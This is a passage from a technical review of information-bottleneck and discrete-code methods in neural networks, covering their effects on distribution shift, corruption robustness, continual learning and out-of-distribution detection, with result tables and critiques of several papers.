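The second term also clusters images by pulling each one towards the mean of its class, much as ProtoPNet's clustering loss pulls patches towards prototypes. A network could lower Ahuja and colleagues' variance penalty by shrinking its outputs. Here, the noise gives distances a fixed scale, so shrinking all the features would bring the class means so close together that the noise would make the classes hard to tell apart.

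The loss penalizes a feature according to how much it varies within a class. Suppose one feature is $+a$ for water and $-a$ for land, and 95% of waterbirds appear over water. The feature's mean for waterbirds is then $0.9a$, and its variance is $0.19a^2$. A feature unrelated to the label that is $+a$ in half the images and $-a$ in the rest would have a penalty of $a^2$, about five times as large. A feature that detects the bird perfectly would have no penalty, but neither would the background feature if the background always matched the bird. CEB should therefore remove irrelevant variation first and penalize a reliable shortcut much less.

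### The ImageNet experiments

Fischer and Alemi trained 86 ImageNet classifiers, using ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152. Six were ordinary networks that differed in depth, width and use of AutoAugment, which alters the training images in automatically chosen ways. For each of these, they trained ten CEB networks, with $\rho$ from 1 to 10. The other 20 used a variant of CEB that classifies by the class means, and they gave similar results. Fischer and Alemi picked the value of $\rho$ with the best accuracy on ordinary test images, so the choice used no information about the shift.

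The table shows results for the ordinary network before the arrow and for CEB after it. Lower is better throughout. The corruption score is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, and the other columns give the percentage of images misclassified.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, corruption error | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 24.0 → 22.8 | 77.0 → 72.0 | 96.8 → 94.9 |
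| ResNet-50 | 22.5 → 21.9 | 64.4 → 62.1 | 94.2 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, double width | 21.8 → 20.2 | 62.0 → 57.8 | 89.8 → 88.1 |
| ResNet-152, no augmentation | 22.4 → 21.6 | 71.9 → 65.7 | 93.4 → 91.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.7 → 19.9 | 57.4 → 55.0 | 87.1 → 86.5 |
| ResNet-152, double width | 20.7 → 19.3 | 57.8 → 53.2 | 84.6 → 82.0 |

Across six networks and 15 corruptions, CEB had the lower error in 89 of 90 comparisons. Augmentation had a larger effect, lowering the ordinary ResNet-50's corruption error by 12.6 points, compared with 5.0 for CEB. On ImageNet-A, even the best network in the table misclassified 82% of the images.

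Networks that do better on clean images usually do better on corrupted ones too, and this accounts for much of CEB's gain on corrupted images. Among networks trained with augmentation but without CEB, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 cut the error on clean images by 1.8 points and the average error on corrupted images by 5.6, or about three points for each point of clean error. With augmentation, CEB cut the corrupted error by two to three points for each point of clean error, so it made the networks no more robust than their clean accuracy would suggest. Without augmentation, the ratio was about 3 for ResNet-50 and 6 for ResNet-152, so compression may have given some extra protection there.

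Fischer and Alemi also compared each ordinary network with the CEB network closest to it in clean accuracy, usually one with stronger compression. The CEB networks were still more accurate on average at every corruption strength, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This suggests that compression does more than raise clean accuracy, although the comparison was not exact because the CEB networks were also more accurate on clean images.

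For the ResNet-50 without augmentation, CEB lowered the error by 7 to 8 points on the three kinds of random noise but by only about one point on defocus and glass blur. CEB adds noise to the features during training, which may partly explain this difference. The ordinary networks were trained without this noise, so these experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the penalty.

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, kept an ordinary network's encoder fixed and trained only the layers after it, on ImageNet and on film reviews. Variational IB and CEB mostly lowered clean accuracy, whereas Fischer and Alemi had found gains on clean images. A penalty applied after a fixed encoder can discard features but cannot change which ones the encoder learns, so Fischer and Alemi's gains may have come from training the encoder with the penalty.

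### Stronger compression and training collapse

Fischer and Alemi compared two compression strengths on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mean corruption error was 61.2 at $\rho=5$ and 52.0 at $\rho=0$. This is a large drop, but the comparison covered only two networks and did not include an ordinary one. Both networks also had the advantage of training augmentation that changed brightness and contrast, which are two of the tested corruptions, so this does not explain the difference between them.

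The result at $\rho=0$ is also puzzling. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which covered 25 values of $\rho$ from −1 to 5, Fischer and Alemi report that only the networks with $\rho$ of at least 1 trained successfully, while the others collapsed to chance accuracy. They do not explain how the $\rho=0$ network in the corruption test avoided collapsing.

A network can easily reduce the penalty to zero by collapsing, which means giving every image the same features and every class the same mean, but the classifier can then only guess. A network that learns the classes too slowly or too imprecisely gains little by leaving the collapsed state. Fischer and Alemi attribute the failures to networks having too little capacity for the amount of compression.

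To make strong compression possible, Fischer and Alemi began training with almost no compression penalty and increased it gradually. Even so, neither ResNet-50 nor its double-width version could be trained on ImageNet at $\rho=0$, the theoretically ideal level of compression. ResNet-152 trained at that setting only after they turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and lowered the learning rate. It then reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 78% to 80% at $\rho=3$.

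### Compression without labels

*Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) applied CEB to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from unlabeled images. It built on two existing methods, SimCLR and BYOL, which train the network to give similar representations to two randomly altered views of the same photograph. SimCLR also pushes apart the representations of different photographs. In the compressed versions, C-SimCLR and C-BYOL, the second view replaces the label, so they penalize the representation for keeping information from one view that the other does not share.

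After training a ResNet-50 this way, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features using labeled ImageNet images, then tested it on shifted images without further training. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs. The two video sets contain frames from ordinary video.

| Test set | SimCLR | C-SimCLR | BYOL | C-BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
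| ImageNet-C | 35.0 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 18.3 | 19.6 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| ObjectNet | 18.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 63.8 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| YouTube-BB | 57.3 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Compression helped on all seven shifted sets, usually by one to three points. On Rendition, it added only 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with more than ten for Mao and colleagues' discrete codes. The networks and training differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results are not evidence that CEB removes texture the way coarse codes do.

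Lee and colleagues also ran the control that the 2020 experiments lacked. In shorter training runs, they added noise to SimCLR's representation but set the penalty weight $\beta$ to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 35.8%. The best weight, $\beta=1$, raised it to 36.7%, so the noise alone provided about three quarters of the gain. On Rendition, the noise did not help, and the best weight added less than half a point over plain SimCLR. Training collapsed at $\beta=2$.

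In this method, noise can act as a bottleneck even without a penalty, because the representations all have length one and the network cannot make its signal larger to overcome the noise. However, the linear classifier reads an earlier layer, before the noise and the compression. The bottleneck can influence which features the network learns, but it does not limit the information available for the final prediction.

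Lee and colleagues suggest smoothness as an explanation. C-SimCLR's penalty discourages the representation from changing much between two views of an image, and a smoother network should react less to small corruptions. They note that the penalty does not guarantee smoothness, because it applies only to the pairs of views seen in training and minimizes a lower bound on how sharply the network's output can change. Smoothness is also no reason to expect the network to ignore a background. Two views of a duck on a lake often both show the lake, so information about the lake is shared between them and is not penalized.

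### The dispute over adversarial tests

Much of the early support for IB training came from tests on adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes chosen to mislead a network. In Fischer and Alemi's journal version, CEB raised one ResNet-50's accuracy on such a test from 0.3% to 19.8%. These tests usually search for harmful changes by following the network's gradient. If the gradient is close to zero or points in unhelpful directions, the search can miss harmful changes that exist, making the network look more resistant than it is.

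*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found signs that some searches for harmful image changes were too weak to test IB networks properly. On handwritten digits, some networks scored above 10% even when the allowed changes were large enough to turn every image solid gray. No classifier can score above 10% when images of all ten digits are identical, so the search must have missed the most harmful changes. With a smaller limit on the changes, repeating a stronger search from more starting points reduced accuracy to zero.

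On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks also had zero accuracy under the strongest tests. The accuracy of the CEB networks varied widely with the random seed, and the best reached 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the resistance of IB networks, but they leave open whether these networks have a real advantage over undefended ones. Weingarten and colleagues later found that IB training improved resistance to several attacks. Their study does not settle whether the advantage is real, because one of those attacks was the kind of single-step attack that had given misleading results on digits.

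This objection applies much less to the corruption results. Every network receives the same corrupted images, and the test does not depend on gradients, so a flat gradient cannot make a network look better than it is.

### Comparisons across image collections

DomainBed is a common framework for testing methods that train on several kinds of images and must classify a new kind. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, used its protocol to rerun 13 existing methods with a ResNet-50. Among them were Ahuja and colleagues' IB-ERM and IB-IRM, which do not use CEB's noise or class means. Accuracy on the unseen kind of image, in percent, was as follows:

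| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.1 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| VLCS | 74.5 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| OfficeHome | 67.1 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 49.0 | 50.3 | 42.8 |
| Average | 68.7 | 68.3 | 64.8 |

On average, ERM ranked third of the 13 methods, IB-ERM tied for sixth and IB-IRM ranked twelfth. The penalty helped ERM only on TerraIncognita, where the average gain over all four camera locations was 1.3 points, with reported spreads of 0.7 and 0.8. Ahuja and colleagues had found a much larger gain of 6.6 points at a single location. IB-IRM, the method they recommend, beat ERM only on VLCS and trailed it by nine points on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in different styles.

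Information bottleneck training improves calibration more consistently than accuracy. Yoshida and Naganuma found that the variants of IRM had similar accuracy on shifted data but that IB-IRM had better average calibration, which agrees with Fischer and Alemi's results for CEB. Better calibration makes a model's confidence more useful on shifted data, even when accuracy does not improve.

### Which features compression removes

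None of these benchmarks contains a known planted shortcut, so their scores cannot show why CEB lowers the error on foggy photographs. The network may have stopped using the background, or it may detect the same mixture of object and background more reliably through fog. ObjectNet comes closest to testing a broken correlation, but it also changes other things at the same time.

Other researchers doubt that compression selects the right features. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue that IB methods leave robust and fragile features entangled, and they add a causal penalty to separate them. Their evidence comes from adversarial tests, so it has the weakness described above. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a tight bottleneck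 also discards informative secondary features that could help a model generalize.

Korshunova and colleagues examine the choice of features more directly, using a small artificial problem whose label is −1 or 1. The first feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always matches the label. The second ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. As in Ahuja and colleagues' two-bit example, an ideal bottleneck would pass on only the sign of the first feature.

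The trained variational IB classifier used both features, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to cause errors. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the approximate objective, its competing terms or the training algorithm may be responsible. The bottleneck's noise could also contribute, because it can hide the sign of the first feature when that feature is close to zero, and the second feature then helps the classifier guess the label.

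## Discrete codes when parts recombine or data arrive in sequence

Discrete codes can also restrict what the parts of a network pass to one another. In a graph neural network (GNN), for instance, each object in a scene has its own node, and the nodes exchange messages, which are vectors that describe how the objects are related. A scene with a new number or arrangement of objects can produce messages unlike any in training. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb et al., 2021) tested whether a shared vocabulary of discrete messages helps with such scenes.

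### Messages from a shared codebook

The method cuts each message, a vector of $m$ numbers, into $G$ segments called heads. It replaces each segment with the nearest of $L$ codebook vectors and joins the results. All heads and all parts of the network share one codebook, which is trained with the same two extra losses as the VQ-VAE. There are $L^G$ possible messages, so adding heads increases their number much faster than adding codebook entries. With 30 entries and 15 heads, a message carries at most about 74 bits.

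The theory concerns any function that the network computes from a message, such as its loss, with values no larger than $\alpha$. Each possible message contributes some amount to the average of this function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the contribution of each message on $n$ training examples differs from its contribution on new data by at most

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{G\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

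For continuous messages, Liu and colleagues divide the space into small regions and get the limit

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)+m\ln(4\sqrt{nm})}{2n}}+\frac{s_kR}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of a message and $s_k$ reflects how steeply the function changes within region $k$. The last term is the sensitivity to noise. It disappears with codes, because noise that leaves the nearest codebook entries unchanged has no effect on the message.

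With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$, 30 entries and 15 heads, the first limit is about $0.05\alpha$. For a continuous message of 100,000 numbers, the second limit is more than $7\alpha$, which is useless because the difference can never exceed $2\alpha$. But these limits apply to only one message or region at a time. The paper's bound on the total loss contains $L^G$, about $10^{22}$ here, rather than its logarithm. No realistic dataset is large enough to make that bound informative, although the continuous version is even worse.

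Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, studies how the size of a single codebook affects the error on a task. The lowest achievable error never rises as the codebook grows, and it approaches zero with unlimited entries. A larger codebook needs more data, however. Part of the error arises when the encoder picks a code other than the best one for the label. For this part, the gap between training and new data is at most

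$$BM\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln|\mathcal F|+1}{N}},$$

where $M$ is the number of entries, $N$ the number of examples, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\mathcal F$ the set of encoders that training can choose from. Doubling the codebook therefore takes four times as many examples for the same guarantee. The task can be classification or reproduction of the input, so the result can describe either task error or reconstruction error.

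Both papers assume that the training and new data come from the same distribution, so neither guarantee covers shifted data. If every training bird has a matching background, Vuong's bound holds even for a codebook whose two entries stand for water and land backgrounds.

### Tests on new scenes and longer sequences

Liu and colleagues added codes to three kinds of network and left the rest of each architecture unchanged, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. In one test, a graph neural network predicted how objects on a 5-by-5 grid would move when pushed, which depends on whether something blocks the way. Training scenes had five objects, and test scenes had three or two. The network with codes predicted the movements better for both test sizes, and the advantage held over a wide range of codebook sizes and numbers of heads.

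The codes in this network replace the sum of all messages that reach a node. Removing objects changes that sum, possibly to values that did not occur in training. Discretization maps the new sum to codes that the rest of the network was trained on, which may explain the gain.

Codes also helped the network predict the motion of three interacting balls when the balls were smaller than in training. In a modular recurrent network trained to add numbers followed by 500 filler tokens, codes improved accuracy when the filler grew to 1,000 tokens. The gain was moderate on handwritten digits at new resolutions, and clearest for the images that differed most from the training data.

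The researchers trained a GNN to predict the next state in eight Atari games, then tested it on a different version of each game from a different starting frame. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Game | Continuous messages | Discrete messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.07 |
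| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.04 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.01 |

The average score rose in every game. Liu and colleagues count six significant improvements, but only five of the p-values are below 0.05 (the one for MsPacman is 0.052), and the difference in Boxing could easily be due to chance.

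In the GNN, discretizing each message before the sum gave much worse and more variable results than discretizing the sum. In the recurrent network, discretizing the inputs or the internal state updates improved on the baseline but helped much less than discretizing the messages. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from restricting communication and not from rounding in general.

Two details weaken the evidence on shift. The researchers set aside some shifted data for validation, such as scenes with four objects, while the baselines kept settings from earlier work. Codes also improved a transformer from 76% to 88% on questions about pairs of colored shapes, where the paper describes no shift, so some of the gains on shifted data may come from a generally better model. None of the tests breaks a correlation between a spurious feature and the label.

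### Tightness that varies by input

A scene with two objects may need a shorter message than a scene with five. In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the network a pool of quantizers with different numbers of heads ($G$) and entries ($L$). An attention mechanism selects one for each input, and training adds a penalty of $G\ln L$ for the selected size. A hierarchical version passes the message through the quantizers in turn, from the most heads to the fewest, before selecting one of the outputs.

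In the theory, a looser code lets the network fit its training data better but raises the limit on the gap between training and new data. A fixed code has to be loose enough for the hardest inputs, which makes it looser than necessary for the rest. Choosing a code size for each input lowers the limit if the average code becomes tighter and the training error does not rise. The limit also rises with the number of quantizers in the pool, so the pool can't be arbitrarily large. As before, the theory covers only data from the training distribution.

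The tests covered the grid and seven Atari games, and the paper describes no distribution shift in them. A fixed code raised the score on Berzerk from 0.436 to 0.584 but lowered it on BankHeist from 0.397 to 0.371 and on MsPacman from 0.152 to 0.135. At least one adaptive version beat the fixed code in seven of the eight environments, though often by less than the spread between runs. The exception was MsPacman, where both adaptive versions scored below 0.06, less than half the fixed code's score.

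The fixed code may have been too tight for BankHeist, where the adaptive versions recovered the lost performance. But adaptive selection does not reliably find the right size. Across the eight environments, it chose tighter codes where the network performed worse, although one might expect hard tasks to need more information. The researchers suggest that training may settle on too little capacity, or that hard tasks benefit from stronger regularization. The drop on MsPacman fits the first explanation.

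In another set of experiments, several agents cooperated in games by sending messages. The fixed code had one head and 16 entries (4 bits), while the adaptive code could use up to four heads and 256 entries (32 bits). The adaptive code's better results in these games may therefore come from its extra capacity.

### Quantized features in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, used codes to group situations that call for the same action. Their agents learn with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A side task rounds the agent's features to the nearest codebook entry and predicts from that entry which action the agent currently prefers. This shapes the features during training, but the agent chooses its actions from the continuous features, so the codes do not restrict the information it can use.

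The groups were easy to interpret in a simple grid world, where the three codes in use matched turning left, turning right and moving forward. In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, a single code could cover situations with different preferred actions.

One of the two versions tested also pushes codebook entries apart and penalizes large values. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, plain PPO averaged 283 steps at the highest level of random measurement noise, the basic version 343 and the version with separated codes 440. In the grid world, when each visible cell was corrupted with probability 0.5, plain PPO scored 0.60, the basic version 0.38 and the version with separated codes 0.67, so the basic codes made the agent much less robust. On CoinRun images with added noise, the gains from the codes were smaller and less consistent.

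Other tests changed the task. The version with separated codes did best on CartPole with cart masses, pole masses and pole lengths not seen in training. In the grid world, all three agents did about equally well when the goal moved to new positions, except in three corners, where plain PPO did worse. On 1,000 unseen CoinRun levels, plain PPO scored 8.71, the basic version 8.59 and the version with separated codes 8.82. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation, which was more than 3.

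The CartPole results are therefore the strongest, but they don't isolate the effect of discretization, because the side task also adds a training signal about actions. An agent with the same side task and no codebook would have been a useful control.

### Codes inside language models

*Codebook Features* adds codebooks to every layer of a trained language model. Each codebook replaces an internal vector with the sum of the $k$ entries closest to it in direction. The whole model is then fine-tuned on its usual task of predicting the next token.

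The drop in accuracy depends on where the codes are and how many are active. Without codes, a 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.4% with 64 active codes and to 46.7% with eight active codes per attention head, about the same as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. A small model trained on children's stories lost only 1.4 percentage points with eight codes per head.

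To interpret a code, the researchers look at the text where it is active, then switch it on elsewhere to see whether the output changes as expected. They first tried this on sequences of numbers generated by a machine with 100 hidden states. Codes that stood for single states identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons. When the researchers replaced one state's code with another's, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. But the version they analyzed made valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks.

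In the Wikipedia model, switching on codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. The output therefore depends on these codes, but a code may not respond only to its apparent topic. In the story model, one code associated with fighting was active on the word "the" but not on the neighboring word "quarrel".

The main experiments include no shifted test, so they do not show whether the features behind the codes are stable.

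### A bottleneck with fixed keys and trainable values

Data can also shift during training, for example when a model learns a few classes at a time. Training on the new classes then tends to overwrite what the model learned about the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses codes to limit which parts of the model each example can change.

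A frozen, pretrained encoder turns an image into a vector. Fixed random projections then turn this vector into several shorter ones, each with its own codebook of key-value pairs. For each short vector, the model finds the nearest key in its codebook and retrieves the paired value. It then averages the retrieved values and converts the average into class probabilities.

The keys come from unlabeled images and then stay fixed, so training changes only the values. Training on images of trucks can therefore affect the prediction for an image of a frog only if they retrieve some of the same values.

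Träuble and colleagues prove a bound on the error on shifted inputs. The bound is the sum of the training error, a term that shrinks with more data, and a term for the effect of the shift. The bound for a model without the bottleneck has a further term for the complexity of the functions the model can learn. With the bottleneck, the shift term is zero if every shifted input keeps the keys it had before. It is therefore zero for mild noise that the encoder and the rounding absorb, but may be above zero if a new background changes the keys.

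The main experiment used CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes and presented one pair at a time, with 2,000 passes over each. The model could not revisit earlier images and received no signal when the classes changed. Final accuracy on all ten classes was 91.3% with a CLIP encoder and 81.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Two encoders pretrained without labels gave 66.3% and 62.5%. On a fifth encoder, the bottleneck reached 77.3%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method that works under the same restrictions. Linear classifiers on the same encoders forgot most of the earlier classes.

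With 4,096 pairs in each codebook, the bottleneck ended at about the same accuracy whether it learned the classes in sequence or all ten at once, for every encoder. With 256 pairs or fewer, learning in sequence gave worse results, probably because more classes shared the same values. That result is good evidence that local updates prevent the forgetting.

The full model's bottleneck is loose, since its 256 codebooks transmit up to 3,072 bits per image. The model has about 10 million trainable parameters, whereas a linear classifier on a ResNet-50 has about 20,000. It protects against forgetting, but even with more parameters it can be less accurate than a linear classifier when all classes are available at once.

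### The same design for text

*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Diera, Galke and colleagues, 2024) adapted the design to BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. The bottleneck worked better when it processed each token's vector before the model averaged the vectors over the text. Accuracy on 20 newsgroup topics was 77.8% in this order and at most 55.9% when the model averaged first.

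The results depend heavily on how the keys are set. The table shows the final accuracy in percent for keys fitted to each new stage of the data, keys fitted to all the training texts in advance, and keys fitted to Wikipedia. The product reviews arrived one product type at a time, and the newsgroups two topics at a time. The last column covers four different language tasks.

| Model | Product reviews | Newsgroups | Four tasks |
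|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, ordinary classifier | 87.42 | 96.35 | 71.90 |
| Keys from each stage | 80.99 | 59.67 | 58.12 |
| Keys from all training texts | 83.93 | 97.06 | 69.65 |
| Keys from Wikipedia | 82.12 | 96.30 | 68.79 |

Refitting the keys at each stage probably does harm because texts from earlier stages then retrieve different values from the ones trained on them. The Wikipedia keys worked nearly as well as keys fitted to all the texts, which are often not known in advance.

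The bottleneck was hardly better than an ordinary classifier on the newsgroups and worse on the four tasks. In both settings, each stage had its own output layer and the model was given the correct one at test time, which already prevents most forgetting. Diera and colleagues also ran a harder test without this information, where eight types of news article arrived one at a time. The bottleneck with Wikipedia keys reached 81.2%, compared with 16.7% for a method that replays stored examples. With 52 types of article, the best scores were 47.8% and 35.8%.

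### Less forgetting and more stable features

Träuble and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment measures how well the model keeps what it has learned, not whether it learned to use stable features. They describe their results as robustness to distribution shift, but the test images show the same ten classes as the training images.

Local updates can protect shortcuts, as well as useful knowledge, from being overwritten. Each example changes only the values it retrieves, and the frozen encoder and the keys determine which features of the input select those values. If the encoder places photographs of lakes close together, they will tend to share keys, and on Waterbirds the values paired with those keys will mostly learn "waterbird". A landbird over water would then retrieve the wrong values at test time. Later training on landbirds in forests would not correct this, because those images retrieve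 other values.

A suitable test would train the bottleneck and a linear classifier on all of Waterbirds at once, with the same frozen encoder, and compare their worst-group accuracy. Forgetting could not affect the result because the data would not arrive in sequence.

The product reviews come closest to separating the two benefits. Vocabulary changes between product types, but words of praise and complaint keep much of their meaning, so a classifier that relies on them can carry over what it learned. On these reviews, the ordinary classifier on frozen BERT beat the three versions of the bottleneck in the table by 3.5 to 6.4 points. Diera and colleagues suggest that keeping knowledge in separate values prevents forgetting but makes that knowledge harder to transfer between products.

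## Measurements of class clustering and transfer

Tight class clusters may involve a trade-off between detecting unfamiliar images and learning new classes, similar to the trade-off Diera and colleagues suggest. CEB's pull toward class means and ProtoPNet's clustering loss both encourage such clusters, but ordinary classifiers also form them.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images, its last-layer features settle into a regular pattern. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, list its four properties:

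- The features of each class shrink toward the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long, with the same angle between every pair. This shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with 100 classes the angle is about 90.6 degrees.
- The last layer's weights line up with the class means.
- The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

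The usual measure of the first property compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_B$. For $C$ classes,

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, which stands in for division. Lower values mean tighter clusters. Suppose a single feature is 0.5 or 1.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 or −1.5 for landbirds. The class means are 1 and −1, the variance between them is 1 and the variance within each class is 0.25, so NC1 is 0.125. If training moves the waterbirds to 0.9 and 1.1 and the landbirds to −0.9 and −1.1, NC1 falls to 0.005. Doubling every value changes nothing, so a network can't lower NC1 just by shrinking its outputs.

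NC1 measures how tight the clusters are, but not which property of the image produced them. Clusters based on the bird and clusters based on a background that always matches it can score equally well, as they can under CEB's penalty.

### Detection and transfer across layers

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured NC1 in the layers of a VGG17 convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They then tested each layer on other datasets, which they treated as containing only new classes.

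To detect unfamiliar images, they used the energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is high when the network gives at least one class a high score $f_k(x)$. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, so a random score would have an error of 95%. To measure transfer, they froze the features, trained a probe on labeled images of the new classes and measured its error on other images of the same classes.

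Across layers and four datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. Layers with tighter clusters (lower NC1) therefore tended to be better at detection and worse at transfer.

The second result, which Harun and colleagues call OOD generalization, measures transfer to a new task, not robustness to a broken correlation. The probe is trained on labels for the new task and can use any information left in the features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with stacked pictures, a probe could tell coats from dresses using the features of a network that had ignored the clothing in its predictions. A network can therefore transfer well even if it relies entirely on a shortcut in its original task.

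The correlations also don't show that clustering causes either effect. Later layers are usually more collapsed, but they also differ from earlier ones in depth, width and how closely they follow the training labels.

### Changing the clustering

Because transfer and detection seemed to conflict, Harun and colleagues assigned them to different layers. They kept the encoder, the main part of the network, from collapsing and used its features for transfer. They added a two-layer projector after the encoder, designed it to collapse, and used its output for detection.

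To keep the encoder's features apart, they added a penalty based on entropy. When a class shrinks to a point, the entropy of its features falls without limit, so rewarding entropy prevents complete collapse. Entropy is hard to compute directly, so the penalty uses distances between neighboring images in a training batch:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert_2 ,$$

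where $\bar z_n$ is the feature vector of image $n$ scaled to length one. Minimizing this pushes each image away from its nearest neighbor. It is the opposite of Ahuja and colleagues' penalty, which lowers entropy to remove spurious features. The two aims are compatible only if the task is fixed in one case and open in the other, because a feature that is useless for today's labels may be needed for tomorrow's.

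They fixed the projector's weights in the ETF shape and scaled its outputs to length one. In the encoder, they replaced batch normalization, which depends on the other images in a batch, with a version that does not. The table compares the percent error of their full method with that of ordinary networks, averaged over eight datasets.

| Network | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, full method | Detection, ordinary | Detection, full method |
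|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 94.9 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 97.4 | 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.7 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 83.2 |

Errors on the original classes rose by less than one percentage point. The detection gains are large partly because the ordinary networks performed about as well as random guessing, and detection remained poor on some datasets. The improved VGG17 accepted 99% of aircraft photographs as familiar. It also accepted 76% of photographs from a dog and cat breed dataset, but ImageNet-100 includes nearly 20 dog breeds, so these animals were similar to the original classes.

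ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, does not fit the explanation. Its detection improved with the full method even though its clusters were slightly looser (NC1 was 2.75 with the full method and 2.47 without it).

Harun and colleagues removed or altered the changes one at a time in the VGG17 to find out what each contributed. The next table lists transfer error for the encoder and detection error for the projector.

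| Version | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error | Projector NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.18 | 41.9 | 0.39 | 65.1 |
| No entropy penalty | 1.31 | 44.6 | 0.26 | 67.5 |
| Entropy penalty doubled | 2.86 | 42.6 | 0.43 | 65.9 |
| Trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.4 | 0.50 | 74.0 |

The transfer results mostly agree with the correlation. Looser clusters in the encoder went with lower transfer error, except that doubling the penalty gave no further gain. A smaller experiment with ten ImageNet classes and no projector gives stronger support. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 lowered transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0%, but raised error on the original classes from 9.2% to 12.8%. The penalty also spread the features across more independent directions, which may have helped transfer as much as the looser clusters did.

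Tighter clusters did not always come with better detection. Fixing the projector's weights and scaling its outputs to length one each tightened its clusters, and they reduced detection error by 8.9 and 3.8 points respectively. But without the entropy penalty, the projector had the tightest clusters in the table and was worse at detection than the full method. It also mattered which layer had the ETF shape, because fixing the final classifier in that shape made detection worse by 4.4 points and transfer worse by 15.6.

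Changing the normalization affected transfer more than adding the entropy penalty did. Returning to batch normalization raised transfer error by 10.1 points, while removing the penalty raised it by 2.7. Batch normalization also lowered the encoder's NC1 from 2.18 to 1.40, but it changes how the network processes every image, so the higher transfer error can't be attributed to clustering alone.

### Why collapse might help or hurt detection

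Ben Ammar and colleagues offer a geometric reason for collapse to help. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and followed the features of images from CIFAR-100 and of photographed street numbers. As training continued, the mean of the unfamiliar images became nearly perpendicular to the class means. Their detector therefore measures how much of an image's feature vector $h$ lies in the main directions of the training features:

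$$\mathrm{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

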